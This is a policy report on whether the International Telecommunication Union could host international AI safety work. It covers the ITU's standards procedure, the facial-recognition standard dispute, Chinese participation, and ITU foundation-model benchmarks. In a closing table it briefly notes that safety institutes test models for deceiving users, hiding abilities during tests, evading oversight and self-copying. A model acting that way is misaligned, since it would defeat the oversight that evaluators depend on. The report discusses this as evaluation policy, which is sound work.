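# Could an existing UN technical agency host international AI safety work? The record of the International Telecommunication Union

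## What AI safety functions are, and what a UN technical agency is

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations agency for telecommunications and digital technology. Governments use it to share out radio frequencies and satellite orbits, agree on technical standards for networks, and help poorer countries build networks. In recent years it has also worked on artificial intelligence, mostly through standards, training and a large summit in Geneva called AI for Good.

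Could an agency like this also host international work on AI safety? Common Dreams reported that the UN's scientific panel on AI is calling for a global governance framework with shared standards and monitoring mechanisms. Somebody would have to run the monitoring, and governments could give that job to an existing organisation or build a new one. The choice depends largely on what the job is, because "AI safety" covers tasks as different as summarising research papers and detecting false claims by a government.

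### Five functions

In this report, an AI safety function is a task that an international body might perform to reduce dangers from AI. Five such functions are worth separating.

Scientific assessment means collecting the research on a question and judging how far to trust it. It produces a report that governments with opposed interests can all cite. The UN already has a body for this, the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence. According to Common Dreams, the idea for the panel came from a 2024 report by an advisory board that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had created.

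Standard-setting means agreeing on one written way of doing something, so that products or tests from different places are comparable. For example, the ITU has worked with the World Health Organization and the World Intellectual Property Organization to produce frameworks for assessing AI tools in clinics, along with worked implementations that national medicine regulators can adapt, according to ITU's *Report on the Implementation of the Strategic Plan* (2026). These frameworks describe how to test a tool, but somebody else still has to do the testing.

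That testing, called evaluation, involves running an AI model through trials to find out what it can do and how it behaves. Each result is about a particular model. For example, a result might be that the model broke into seven of ten practice computer networks without human help. National AI institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, evaluate frontier models, which are the most capable models at a given time.

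Verification means checking whether a state or company is keeping a commitment, and it ends in a finding of compliance or breach. The best-known example is nuclear verification by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which must report non-compliance to both the Security Council and the General Assembly under the *1957 Agreement Governing the Relationship Between the United Nations and the IAEA* (Centre for International Law, 2019). An AI equivalent might be a finding that a company had trained a more powerful model than its government had promised to allow.

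Finally, incident reporting means gathering accounts of failures and misuse and passing them on to others who could face the same problems. Its output is a notice, such as a warning to every member government that a certain trick defeats the safeguards on a widely used model. The ITU constitution already contains a roughly similar duty, requiring a state that suspends its international telecommunication service to notify all the other members immediately through the Secretary-General.

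Evaluation and verification require much more from a host than the other three functions. Scientists can assess published work, and engineers can draft a standard from whatever information they choose to share. Incident reporting requires more trust because people must admit failures, but whoever files the report still decides what it includes. An evaluator needs access to the model, often before release and sometimes with its safeguards off, as well as the computing power to run it and staff who can draw out abilities that an ordinary user would never see. A leak from the evaluator could expose instructions for an attack or the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy.

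Verification has all of these difficulties, and the inspected party may also be cheating, so the inspector cannot let that party choose what to show. The host therefore needs a right to inspect that continues even when inspection becomes inconvenient, and enough independence to issue a finding against a powerful member.

### What makes an agency "specialised"

The term "specialised agency" comes from Article 57 of the United Nations Charter, which applies it to bodies "established by intergovernmental agreement and having wide international responsibilities" in economic, social, health and related fields. Under Article 63, the UN's Economic and Social Council negotiates an agreement linking each agency to the UN, and the General Assembly approves it.

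A specialised agency therefore has its own treaty, membership and budget. These articles give the UN the power to consult and recommend. It can urge the ITU to act on AI, but the ITU's members decide whether to do so.

The ITU, for example, was 82 years old when it joined the UN family through a contract between the two organisations. The UN General Assembly's *Draft Agreement Between the United Nations and the International Telecommunications Union* (1947) records that the Economic and Social Council took up the text on 16 August 1947. The ITU's conference approved it on 4 September and the General Assembly on 15 November, according to WIPO's *Agreement between the United Nations and the International Telecommunication Union* (1947).

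Unlike a technical agency, the UN Secretariat has no treaty or members of its own. It is the UN's staff, working under the Secretary-General. The General Assembly could set up an AI office there by resolution, and the office would answer to the UN's political organs in New York. An AI office at the ITU would instead answer to the ITU's conferences, where most delegates come from communications ministries and regulators.

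The IAEA fits neither description. It has its own treaty and members, yet it "is not a specialized agency within the meaning of the Charter", according to *The Constitutional Background*, a handbook text from UNSCEB, the board that coordinates the heads of UN bodies. The same text also uses "specialized agencies" to cover the IAEA, so some loose usage is normal. Under the 1957 agreement, the IAEA is an autonomous organisation that reports to the General Assembly every year and notifies the Security Council when its work raises questions within the Council's competence. This direct line to the Security Council is the difference that matters most for AI, because a finding of cheating is useful only if it reaches somebody who can act on it. The IAEA has about 2,500 staff, laboratories in Austria, Monaco and Italy, and a 35-member Board of Governors, according to its *The "Atoms for Peace" Agency*.

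The legal label does not determine an agency's powers or how it pays its staff, though. The IAEA can inspect because states agreed to inspection in its Statute and in later safeguards agreements, and nothing in Article 57 stops states from writing similar powers into the treaty of a specialised agency. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund are specialised agencies, but UNSCEB notes that their agreements with the UN leave them outside its common personnel standards. The ITU and the IAEA follow those standards. An AI agency that had to compete with technology companies for staff would presumably want terms like the World Bank's. Under Article 59 of the Charter, the UN is to start negotiations among the states concerned, where appropriate, to create new specialised agencies.

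### The ITU in outline

The ITU dates from 1865, when governments signed the first International Telegraph Convention in Paris (Bulgaria's Ministry of Transport and Communications, *International Telecommunication Union (ITU)*). It had 20 members then (ITU, *Collection of the basic texts of the International Telecommunication Union*, 2011). It now has 194 member states and more than 1,000 members from industry and academia (ITU, 2026).

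The ITU's work falls into three sectors. The radio sector allocates bands of the spectrum and registers frequencies and satellite orbits, so that one country's transmitters do not interfere with another's. The standards sector studies technical questions and adopts standards, called Recommendations, which are voluntary unless a state writes them into law. Committees of states and companies, known as study groups, draft these standards. The development sector runs assistance projects. According to the ITU, there were 106 of them in 2025, worth a total of 79.7 million Swiss francs.

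The ITU's highest body is the Plenipotentiary Conference, which meets every four years. It sets general policy and financial limits, can amend the constitution, and elects the leadership. The latest conference met in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026, with 179 member states (Gibson, 2026, *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*). Between conferences, a Council of 48 states governs on its behalf. The Secretary-General, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, runs the staff. She won a second term in Doha with 164 of 173 votes (Pham, *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general*).

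Companies join the ITU as "Sector Members". Under its constitution, they may chair meetings and take part in adopting Recommendations, but only states have formal votes, one each. For AI, this arrangement is unusual and, at least on paper, useful, because the firms that build the models could participate without controlling the outcome.

### Five tests of credibility

This report uses the five tests below to judge whether a body could be trusted with one of the five functions. No treaty provides a checklist, so the tests are the report's own. It uses them because each covers a way an international AI body could exist and still be useless.

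The first test is legal authority. A host passes if its treaty, or a later agreement that states have accepted, covers the function and grants the powers needed to perform it. It fails if the function falls outside its purposes or if it could act only by invitation. A resolution is usually enough for a voluntary standard or a scientific report, but verification requires that states already have a duty to give the host access.

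The purposes in the ITU constitution all concern telecommunications, and its power to undertake studies, make regulations and publish information covers "telecommunication matters". Amending the constitution requires the support of two-thirds of the accredited delegations with a vote, and an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. Before the Doha conference, the United States asked for no change to any part of the constitution in its *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026), arguing that members could adjust policy through "more dynamic mechanisms". In practice, the ITU's role in AI is based on a conference resolution, Resolution 214 of 2022.

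Technical competence is easier to define than to measure. A competent host can do the work itself, or at least notice when someone else has done it badly. One sign of failure would be a host that passes on a developer's test results because it has no means of repeating the tests. Standard-setting requires less in-house expertise, since the secretariat can borrow experts from its members and mostly needs to run good meetings. Borrowing works much less well for evaluation, because many of the best experts work for the companies whose models are being tested. The ITU's 2026 Council divided a little over 11 million francs of savings from the previous year among a list of needs, including, the ITU reported, short-term staffing for AI for Good and other initiatives. Short-term staffing is normal for a summit, but a testing laboratory would need long-term staff.

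A host is independent if the people who reach a finding take no instructions from the states and companies it concerns, and can publish without their consent. It fails this test if a member can delay the text until it no longer matters. The ITU constitution's written rules on independence are strong. Staff may not seek or accept instructions from any government, nor hold a financial interest in a telecommunications business. Members of the ITU's Radio Regulations Board, a part-time panel of elected experts, serve as "custodians of an international public trust" and must keep out of decisions that directly concern their own governments. Written rules alone do not guarantee independence, and they matter less for standards, which members negotiate and where everyone expects them to push their interests.

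The fourth test covers access to models and the protection of secrets, which are in tension. A host fails if developers will not give it the material it needs, however good its security is, or if they do and the material leaks. A host can pass the test for scientific assessment with almost no access, but it cannot begin to evaluate an unreleased model without access.

Under the 1957 agreement between the UN and the IAEA, as published by the Centre for International Law, neither body has to hand over information if doing so would break a confidence. But that protection is subject to another article, under which the IAEA gives the Security Council, on request, the information it needs to keep the peace. AI companies would probably read this exception closely, because a company that gave its secrets to an AI agency on the same terms would have to consider which Security Council members might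 see those secrets.

The states where frontier models are built, today mainly the United States and China, must also accept the host. This requires only that their governments let their companies cooperate and do not try to shut the function down. If either government forbids cooperation, the host fails this criterion because it cannot access that country's models.

Acceptance can also shift within a few years. The United States helped to propose Resolution 214 in 2022, according to CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU "Artificial Intelligence" Resolution*, an opinion piece by Anthony Rutkowski. Before the Doha conference, it proposed changes that, by Rutkowski's account, would prohibit ITU work in support of AI governance, regulation and ethics. China joined India and Viet Nam in a separate proposal that Rutkowski calls modest. The conference ended with governments in consensus on AI, according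 to a headline in ITU's *Press Releases, Media Advisories and Statements*. But agreeing to a resolution is much easier for a government than giving foreign inspectors access to its best models, so I would not treat agreement to a resolution as much evidence that a government would accept inspections.

The same body can thus pass the tests for one function and fail them for another. A respected standards organisation with no right of entry and no secure laboratory may do very well in charge of a standard for reporting AI accidents, but it would lack the means to verify a limit on training. Strength on one test also cannot make up for failure on another, since even brilliant staff cannot inspect a site they are not allowed to enter.

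### The case for an existing agency, and the case against

The best argument for using an existing agency is that the slow work of setting one up is already done. Nearly every state belongs to the ITU, including the United States, China and the many countries that will use frontier models without building any, so its findings would not look like the work of a few rich countries. It has a headquarters, staff and procedures for working in six languages. The 1947 convention on the privileges and immunities of specialised agencies, whose text appears in UIA's *International Associations Statutes Series*, covers it by name. In countries that have joined the convention, these immunities help protect an agency from lawsuits and its files from seizure. The ITU can also take on new work without a new treaty. At the 2022 Plenipotentiary, members adopted six new resolutions, revised 56 and started a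 major line of work on AI, by the ITU's count, and no parliament had to ratify any of those resolutions first. A new organisation could spend years on negotiation and ratification before it hired anyone, while AI development continued.

The best argument against using an existing agency is that AI safety work would inherit the agency's purposes and disputes. States designed the ITU to make networks connect, and under its constitution they kept "entire freedom" over their military radio installations, which is a discouraging precedent for checks on a technology with military uses. The Internet Society, a non-profit that campaigns for an open internet, objected in its *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) to any use of ITU resolutions to extend the agency's authority over internet governance and standards. States that share this objection may resist an AI mandate for reasons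 that have little to do with AI. Using the ITU would also save less time than it seems to, since the next ordinary Plenipotentiary is not due until 2030. ITU Secretary-General Bogdan-Martin told delegates in Doha that emerging technologies are advancing faster than institutions can adapt, according to Xinhua's *Int'l telecom body chief urges cooperation to bridge digital divide* (2026). The ITU's immunities are also less of an advantage than they seem, because the convention also provides for any agency that later joins the UN system under Articles 57 and 63 of the UN Charter, which could include a new AI agency.

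## How the ITU writes technical standards, and who writes them

Of the five AI safety functions, standard-setting is the closest to the ITU's ordinary work. More than 4,000 of its Recommendations are in force, according to *Who drives the international standardisation of telecommunication and digitalisation?* (Klotz, 2023). One of the newest, Recommendation F.743.36, sets requirements for software that recognises vehicles in surveillance video. Its approval took a long time and apparently caused little controversy. Less than a year before taking on that work, the ITU had taken on a draft on recognising faces, with two of the same editors. That draft ended in an international dispute and never became a standard. Comparing the two is a fairly good way to see what the procedure stops and what it lets through.

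### From a study question to a draft

Work starts with a Question, the ITU's name for an area of study that a study group takes on for several years. Under Resolution 1, the sector's rules of procedure (ITU, 2022), a study group can propose a Question once the states and companies present agree that it has a clear purpose, is urgent enough and overlaps little with other work. Normally at least four members must also commit to helping, for example by supplying an editor or hosting meetings. If the Question has policy or regulatory implications, all member states get two months to reply, and it passes if 70 per cent of those that reply are in favour.

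The vehicle standard belongs to a Question on machines that interpret images. ITU's *Intelligent visual systems and services* justifies the work largely by market growth, citing a forecast that the video surveillance business would nearly double in five years. Privacy appears in one of the sixteen study items, together with security.

Within a Question, members propose work items, each meant to produce one document. The vehicle item began in July 2018 with a contribution, ITU's *Proposed new work item on requirements for vehicle recognition application* (2018), and joined the work programme that August. A contribution is a written proposal from a state or company for a new draft or a change to an existing one. Members influence a standard through contributions, and Klotz points out that the ITU itself calls its process "contribution-driven".

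The secretariat organises the meetings, but volunteers do the drafting. An editor, usually an employee of some organisation, merges what the meeting has accepted into the next version. ITU's work item *Requirements for vehicle recognition application in intelligent video surveillance systems* (2018) lists three editors, including Yuan Zhang, presumably the Yuan Zhang of China Telecom who by 2025 co-chaired the working party responsible for this Question. The draft then took seven years to mature, far longer than the roughly two years delegates describe as typical.

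### Two routes to approval

Every draft follows one of two approval routes. Under Resolution 1, drafts that have policy or regulatory implications, or whose scope is in doubt, normally go through the slower Traditional Approval Process. All others normally go through the faster Alternative Approval Process. The members at a study group meeting can switch a draft to the other route by consensus, and if they cannot agree, the states can vote on the switch. A Recommendation has the same status whichever way it was approved.

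On the fast route, a study group or one of its working parties gives its "consent", meaning that the people present think the draft is ready. The head of the sector's secretariat announces this, and a four-week last call for comments begins. Any member state or Sector Member can object, giving reasons and suggesting changes. If nobody sends comments other than corrections of typing errors, the draft becomes a Recommendation at the end of the four weeks without another meeting.

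If a draft receives a substantive comment, the study group's chair decides how to proceed, in consultation with the secretariat. The chair can hold the draft for the next meeting, if that is soon, or have experts resolve the comments and then open an additional three-week review. As before, the draft is approved if no one comments during that review, while any further comment sends it to a meeting. At the meeting, members must try to reach agreement without opposition. If they fail, the draft still passes unless at least two of the states present oppose it.

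A company can therefore delay a text on the fast route, but it needs governments to stop one. A single government has more power than the two-state rule alone gives it, because any state at the meeting can declare that the text has policy implications, which can move it to the slow route. These rules come from a working text of Recommendation A.8 that the ITU (2023) prepared while discussing revisions. The January 2024 edition did not change the approval process itself, according to the ITU (2024).

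The slow route takes the decision away from companies. After the study group has "determined" that a draft is mature, the secretariat must give at least three months' notice of the meeting that will decide on it and circulate the text in the official languages at least a month before the meeting. It also asks states whether the meeting may consider approving the draft. The meeting may do so if at least 70 per cent of the states that answer yes or no agree, or if no state answers.

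At the meeting, one state can block approval by opposing it. A state with milder doubts can attach a reservation, abstain, or ask for up to four more weeks to decide. A blocked draft returns to the study group. If the group repeatedly fails to agree, the draft can go to the World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly, the sector's conference held every four years, where states can vote.

The ITU created the fast route because it had been slower than its competitors. Until 1988, according to Lightwave's *ITU-T accelerates standards process*, it approved Recommendations only at the end of each four-year study period, and even in the late 1990s approval typically took nine months. The fast route, adopted in October 2000, was supposed to cut this to as little as ten weeks, and it can be quicker. ITU's *Requirements for big data enhanced visual surveillance services* (2019) received a study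 group's consent on 29 March 2019 and was a Recommendation by 14 May, 46 days later.

Nearly all drafts now take the fast route, at least in the study group that covers multimedia. At its January 2025 meeting, Study Group 21 sent 43 drafts down the fast route and two down the slow one, according to the ITU (2025). Both of the slow drafts dealt with generative AI. A catalogue entry for ITU's *Recommendation F.748.57* (2025) dates both to October 2025, so the slow route took about nine months. A draft benchmark for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots, took the fast route.

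For AI, the rules on amending a standard may matter as much as the speed of approval. As a guideline, members should not normally seek to amend a new Recommendation for at least two years, unless the amendment merely complements the text or corrects a significant error or omission. This stability suits plugs and video formats, which manufacturers build into hardware. But a method for testing frontier models could be badly out of date after two years, and its users would have to argue that each update falls under one of the exceptions.

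### How a voluntary text comes to bind

ITU Recommendations are voluntary, but Klotz notes that governments often write them into national law, which makes them compulsory. The telephone numbering plan for North America, for example, conforms to the ITU's Recommendation E.164. Trade law also encourages governments to follow ITU standards. Members of the World Trade Organization are generally supposed to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards where these exist. Klotz counts the ITU among the standards bodies that matter most for those rules, along with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which covers most industries, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which covers electrical technology. A government that departs from an ITU standard may have to explain why.

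Procurement can have the same effect without any law. If a city's tender asks for equipment that meets an ITU standard, a company whose product the standard was modeled on has an advantage. ZTE, a Chinese equipment maker, was among the companies behind a proposed standard for smart street lights that closely matched its own product, according to a source quoted in Biometric Update's *Standards for biometric surveillance being drafted for ITU by Chinese businesses*. Tom Duesterberg of the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, said in Axios' *China's move on face-recognition standards* (2019) that China offers poorer countries equipment and funding on condition that they use these standards.

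Developing countries may also adopt ITU texts because they have few alternatives. In the Financial Times' *Chinese tech groups shaping UN facial recognition standards*, Richard Wingfield, a lawyer at Global Partners Digital, a company that works on human rights online, said African states tend to go along with the ITU because they lack the resources to write standards themselves. This is plausible, but the evidence is limited, since Biometric Update and Wouters's *Corporations and the Making of Public Standards in International Law* both quote the same remark. None of the three gives the number of countries that have put a particular ITU surveillance text into law or a contract.

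### Standards that spread and standards that lost

The ITU's most successful standards are widely used but little known. X.509, which dates from 1988, defines the format of digital certificates, the signed files a browser uses to check that it has reached a bank's real website. Almost every secure connection on the web depends on it. The ITU has also written the dominant video formats jointly with ISO and IEC, including H.264 and its successors. The three organizations still work together. In January 2025, the ITU's Study Group 21 met alongside the ISO/IEC committee for the same field, and the two held a workshop on the next format, H.267.

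The ITU's largest failure was Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a full set of networking protocols that it developed with ISO in the late 1970s and the 1980s. Governments expected computers everywhere to communicate using OSI, with X.400 for e-mail. The US government required OSI in federal purchasing from 1990 and dropped the requirement in 1995. By then the simpler internet protocols had won, largely because they were already in use, cheap to adopt and open for anyone to improve.

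This history should temper the earlier argument about binding force. Government endorsement helped ITU standards where engineers also wanted them, and X.509 spread only after internet engineers adapted it for the web. OSI lost despite having plenty of official support. An ITU standard for AI safety testing would face a similar problem. A handful of companies build the frontier models, and if they found the method useless, they would keep using their own unless a government forced them to change.

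### The dispute over facial recognition

The face recognition draft entered the ITU's work programme in November 2017 as ITU's *Requirements for face recognition application in visual surveillance systems* (2017). It attracted little outside attention for two years, which is not surprising because outsiders could not read it. The October 2019 version, ITU's *Requirements for face recognition application in visual surveillance* (2019), was open only to users of the members' document system.

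In December 2019 the Financial Times reported, based on leaked documents, that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among the companies proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and for surveillance of cities and vehicles. According to Biometric Update, the facial recognition draft required storing features such as race, skin colour, birthmarks and scars in a database. The study group planned to finish the draft by the end of the year and use the fast route.

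Critics argued that the draft strayed from engineering into policy. Wouters reports that it covered uses such as police identity checks, employee attendance and tracking a person's movements, and contained no safeguards for privacy or personal data. Mehwish Ansari of Article 19, a human rights group, said ITU standards meetings had "virtually no human rights, consumer protection, or data protection experts present". Axios also gave the opposing argument that a technical standard normally explains how to encode a file and leaves others to decide what the file may contain, so a standards body may be a poor place to settle a human rights dispute.

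The European Commission asked for the slow route in spring 2020, arguing that the draft clearly had policy implications. The United States, Canada and Australia shared its concerns and questioned whether the ITU had any mandate to adopt norms in this field. Romania added that countries should agree on ethical limits before standardising anything. According to the ITU's record, the draft changed route in March 2020 and a further decision in June confirmed the change.

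China Telecom pressed for approval again in December 2020. Twenty EU states opposed it, as did the European Commission, the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. Wouters says a China Telecom employee chaired the meeting and seemed to have difficulty accepting that there was no consensus. The group agreed to stop work in April 2021.

So many governments objected that they could have defeated the draft on the fast route as well. The leak probably mattered more than the change of route, because it alerted foreign ministries and privacy officials, who sent people to oppose the draft.

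The ITU did approve other surveillance standards. In June 2019 it approved ZTE and China Mobile's smart street light design, which had an option for AI video monitoring, according to TechSpot's *Leaked documents show Chinese tech companies are shaping UN facial recognition standards*. In December 2022, after the face recognition draft had failed, the ITU published *Requirements and architecture of an algorithm-training system for intelligent video surveillance* (2022). Study Group 21 approved two more texts in January 2025, both on video surveillance for power grids, and by that October it had a draft titled *Foundation model-based intelligent video surveillance systems* (2025).

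The vehicle standard stayed on the fast route. ITU's *Requirements for vehicle recognition application in intelligent video surveillance systems* (2025) records consent on 17 October 2025, and the ITU's file is dated December 2025. The summary mentions data security requirements and lists public security and "smart city governance" among the uses (ITU, 2025). A system that follows cars around a city raises many of the same privacy questions as one that follows faces. The only apparent reason that one text was treated as having policy implications and the other was not is that governments made an issue of one of them.

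### Who does the work

Klotz has the best data on who writes ITU standards. He used the ITU's website to collect the contributions made to all eleven study groups between the start of 2000 and September 2022, then removed those with no clear author. That left 49,076 contributions from 807 organisations, of which 153 were national governments. He assigned each of the others to the country of its headquarters.

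Chinese organisations submitted 35 per cent of the total contributions, South Korean ones 12 per cent and American ones 9 per cent. China's share of each year's contributions rose from about 4 per cent in 2002 to 31 per cent in 2010 and 55 per cent in 2021. Five companies, Huawei, ZTE, China Mobile, China Unicom and China Telecom, account for almost a quarter of everything submitted since 2000.

These figures measure effort but are a weak measure of influence. Klotz counts a one-page correction the same as a complete draft, and does not trace which contributions ended up in an approved text. His data also stop in 2022, before most of the ITU's work on generative AI.

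The main quantitative study of leadership posts, Baron and Kanevskaia's *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization*, covers three bodies other than the ITU: 3GPP, which writes mobile phone standards; the IEEE group responsible for Wi-Fi; and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes most internet protocols. It compares attendance with working group chairs at each. Westerners were still a clear majority of attendees, and the Chinese share of chairs was well below the Chinese share of attendees. Huawei, however, had in recent years sent more people than any other company to each of the three bodies, and like other large firms it held more chairs than its attendance would predict.

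Baron and Kanevskaia also found that experience in a standards body is the best predictor of becoming a chair. Huawei's representatives attend meetings most regularly, and the company has hired far more standards veterans than its rivals have, so its share of chairs will probably grow.

Earlier studies found that China's share of leadership posts at the ITU was rising. States and companies nominate candidates for study group chairs, and the assembly, which meets every four years, appoints them, taking into account competence and geographical balance. Chairs have real power, since they keep order, rule on motions and can suspend a meeting. On the fast route for approving standards, they also decide how to handle objections.

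The 2025 leadership of Study Group 21 is a more recent but narrow example. Its chair, Noah Luo, works for Huawei. The eleven vice-chairs come from eleven other countries, including the United Kingdom, India, Kenya, Brazil and the United States. The American vice-chair works for Nokia, a Finnish company, and co-chairs the group's working party on AI with Yuan Zhang. The January meeting drew 499 participants from 39 countries, only about a fifth of the ITU's member states.

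### Capture, or just turning up

Critics in the United States describe China's influence at the ITU as capture. Heritage Foundation's *Countering China’s Growing Influence at the International Telecommunication Union* argues that China has for years placed its citizens in influential posts and subsidised its companies' participation. Pollock and Taylor, in *Understanding China’s Engagement in Technical Standards Bodies*, are less hostile to the institutions but agree that China's skilful use of procedure caught democratic countries "napping".

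The usual reply is that China did the work while Western firms went elsewhere. According to the Financial Times, North American and European companies dominate the IETF, IEEE and 3GPP, so everybody else tends to drive standards at the ITU. Klotz's numbers mostly support this. The United States had 132 contributing organisations, more than any other country, but they averaged only 34 contributions each over almost 23 years. The 78 Chinese organisations averaged 217. South Korea's fifteen averaged nearly 400, though nobody accuses South Korea of capturing the ITU. More than half of the American contributions went to a single study group, whose work includes the optical networks that carry long-distance traffic, so American firms evidently took part mainly where they had something to sell.

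Two other replies are weaker when applied to the ITU, because both concern standards bodies in general. Atlantic Council's *Standardizing the future* (2021) found Chinese representation far from disproportionate, and the US telecoms industry association TIA (2022) argued that fears of Chinese influence underestimate the protection that consensus rules give. At the ITU, however, one country supplied more than half of the contributions in 2021. The consensus rules did hold on face recognition and against New IP, a Chinese plan for a redesigned internet protocol. But they protect only those who attend the meetings or read the last-call notices, and the vehicle standard suggests how much can pass when few governments are interested.

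The subsidy argument is harder to dismiss. If a government pays companies to submit proposals, the number of contributions partly reflects its policy, and unsubsidised rivals will give up first. Klotz's data cannot separate subsidised contributions from useful ones. Wouters adds that Western governments have long worked closely with their own companies in standards bodies and that these bodies helped preserve Western influence, so some of the alarm is about losing that influence.

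Capture seems too strong a word for the ITU as a whole, because its procedure gives determined opponents ample means to stop a text. The procedure does much less to ensure that a text is good, since it depends on volunteers who have a reason to take part, and labs with no stake in telecommunications have had little reason to. An AI safety standard drafted there could therefore be poor even if everyone acted properly.

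### How the IETF and ISO/IEC differ

The IETF has no formal membership. Baron and Kanevskaia explain that anyone can join its mailing lists, read the drafts and comment, and that it expects participants to speak as individual experts rather than for their employers. A draft goes through a public last call of at least two weeks, and a committee of senior engineers then decides whether to publish it. To reach the highest grade of internet standard, a protocol also needs at least two independent implementations that work together. The ITU's fast route has no comparable test of whether a standard works in practice.

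ISO and IEC work through national bodies. Each body is supposed to bring a position that its country's industry has agreed on, whereas at the ITU the government sets the national position. National bodies have twelve weeks to vote on a draft. It passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from countries active in the committee are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. A single country therefore cannot block a text at ISO or IEC, although it can on the ITU's slow route.

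These differences affect who could get an AI safety concern heard. A researcher who spots a flaw in an IETF draft can write to its mailing list. At ISO, the same researcher would have to persuade a national committee, and at the ITU, a government or a member organisation. Privacy experts might have criticised the face recognition draft two years earlier if they had been able to read it.

But moving the work elsewhere would not remove corporate or Chinese influence. All these bodies rely on volunteers, many of whom have employers with a stake in the result. Tom Barrett of the United States Studies Centre found in *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* that China is now the most active participant across ISO and IEC. The centre's summary, *Report calls for reinforcing international standards bodies to counter growing concerns*, links China's rise to declining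 involvement by the United States and its allies. The growth is not uniform, though. Baron and Kanevskaia cite figures in which the number of ISO and IEC committee secretariats held by China fell from 88 to 75 between 2019 and 2020.

Openness can also fail under political pressure. After the United States restricted trade with Huawei in 2019, IEEE and 3GPP issued statements on dealing with the affected companies, then revoked or reversed them when members objected. A standards body for AI safety would need Chinese and American engineers to exchange technical information that either government might restrict. The ITU's status as a UN agency would not exempt them from their own countries' export laws.

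## The ITU's work on testing AI models

In 2025, the ITU approved two general standards for testing foundation models. Recommendation F.748.44, from March, describes a benchmark, a set of test questions with a method for scoring the answers. Recommendation F.748.77, from December, describes how to run an assessment from start to finish. Both deal mainly with a model's quality as a product. They still matter for AI safety because by July 2026 a state-backed Chinese academy was leading an effort to build an international testing system on F.748.44, and whoever runs such a system could later add other tests.

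### What a tester would do

According to its table of contents, F.748.44, ITU's *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2025), sets requirements for understanding, generation, reasoning, knowledge, reliability and robustness. Other parts cover the test datasets, the testing method and tool, and automated and manual evaluation. The datasets include multiple-choice and "subjective" questions at several levels of difficulty, according to a Study Group 21 web page, ITU's *Foundation Models Evaluation & Assessment*. A simple program can mark multiple-choice answers, but subjective questions, such as a request to summarise a customer's complaint, usually need a human or a second AI model to mark them.

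F.748.77 sets out the procedure for such a test. According to CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models*, the tester works out what the assessment is for, prepares the test environment and datasets, runs the model, analyses the results and may then publish them. The assessment covers functionality, accuracy, reliability, security, interactivity and applicability to real use. Testing tools should produce consistent results, disclose their metrics and avoid favouring particular models or technologies.

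Suppose a telephone company in Kenya wants a model to answer customers in Swahili and English. Its testers might collect two thousand questions, some with one right answer (which of these four tariffs includes roaming?) and some open-ended. They could repeat a few hundred with spelling mistakes to test robustness. Then they would put the same questions to each model, mark the answers and tabulate the scores by model and ability. The results would help the company choose a model, but they would not show whether any of the models could help someone make a weapon, because the company would have had little reason to test for that.

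The ITU's stated aims for F.748.44 fit this example. According to the ITU summary, the standard should make models comparable, help industry analyse and improve them, and help users build and select products. Neither that summary nor the one for F.748.77 mentions a pass mark, a certificate or a duty to report results.

The related standards are similar. F.748.74 covers models that handle images or sound as well as text, and uses measures such as word error rate, which counts the mistakes in a transcript. Another ITU text includes a measure of how quickly a language model service starts to answer. The AI Standards Hub's catalogue lists ITU standards from March 2025 on evaluating AI agents, on AI that writes code and on software that monitors drivers' behaviour. According to the ITU, Study Group 21 had published more than 150 AI-related Recommendations by November 2025, so the organisation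 has plenty of practice at writing such documents.

The ITU can also write standards fairly fast. According to its work programme, it opened the work item for F.748.44 in June 2024 and approved the standard through its fast approval route on 16 March 2025. The entry names four editors but not their employers. F.748.77 received consent on 17 October 2025, the same day as the vehicle recognition standard, and was approved on 14 December, according to ITU records. The specific benchmark, F.748.44, therefore came out nine months before the general framework, F.748.77. This order is odd but probably did no harm.

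### What national institutes test

National AI institutes examine how someone could use a model to cause harm and what the model might do without being asked. The UK AI Security Institute has tested for all four of the dangers below. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, focuses on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

| Danger | What an institute tries to find out | Nearest item in the two ITU standards |
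|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Whether the model gives real help with making biological or chemical weapons | Knowledge and reasoning, where a higher score is better |
| Cyberattack | Whether the model can find and exploit flaws, or work through a practice network without human help | Security, which seems to concern attacks on the model more than attacks by it |
| Deception | Whether the model misleads its users, or hides abilities during a test | Accuracy and reliability, which pick up wrong answers whatever their cause |
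| Loss of control | Whether the model could evade oversight, copy itself or acquire resources | None |

No heading in F.748.44 refers to any of these dangers. There is probably some overlap, since a test of reliability could include some harmful requests, and CADE's account of F.748.77 mentions adversarial inputs and safe operation in practice. F.748.77 would clearly cover a test that tried to trick a bank's chatbot into revealing customer records. Institutes do related work when they try to get past a model's safeguards.

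Adding more questions to a product benchmark would not make it a safety test, because a high score means different things in the two kinds of testing. A model that knows more virology does better on a product benchmark, but a safety institute may see the same result as a warning. A total score that rewards knowledge can therefore go up as a model becomes more dangerous.

The two kinds of testing also differ in how hard the tester should try. A fair comparison of products requires asking every model the same questions under the same conditions. F.748.77 calls for consistency, which suits this well. An institute, by contrast, wants to know the most a model can do. Its staff may give the model special tools, allow it hundreds of attempts or have the developer switch off its safeguards, and the methods that get the best results from one model may not help with another. A model's failure on a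 standard test is useful information for a buyer, but it is weak evidence that a determined attacker could not get the model to do the task.

Openness is also a problem for safety testing. F.748.77 calls for transparent tools and reproducible methods, which protect buyers from rigged results. But publishing test questions about weapons could help people who intend harm, and developers can train a model on any published questions until the scores mean little. An institute therefore has to keep some of its testing secret and still persuade others to trust the results.

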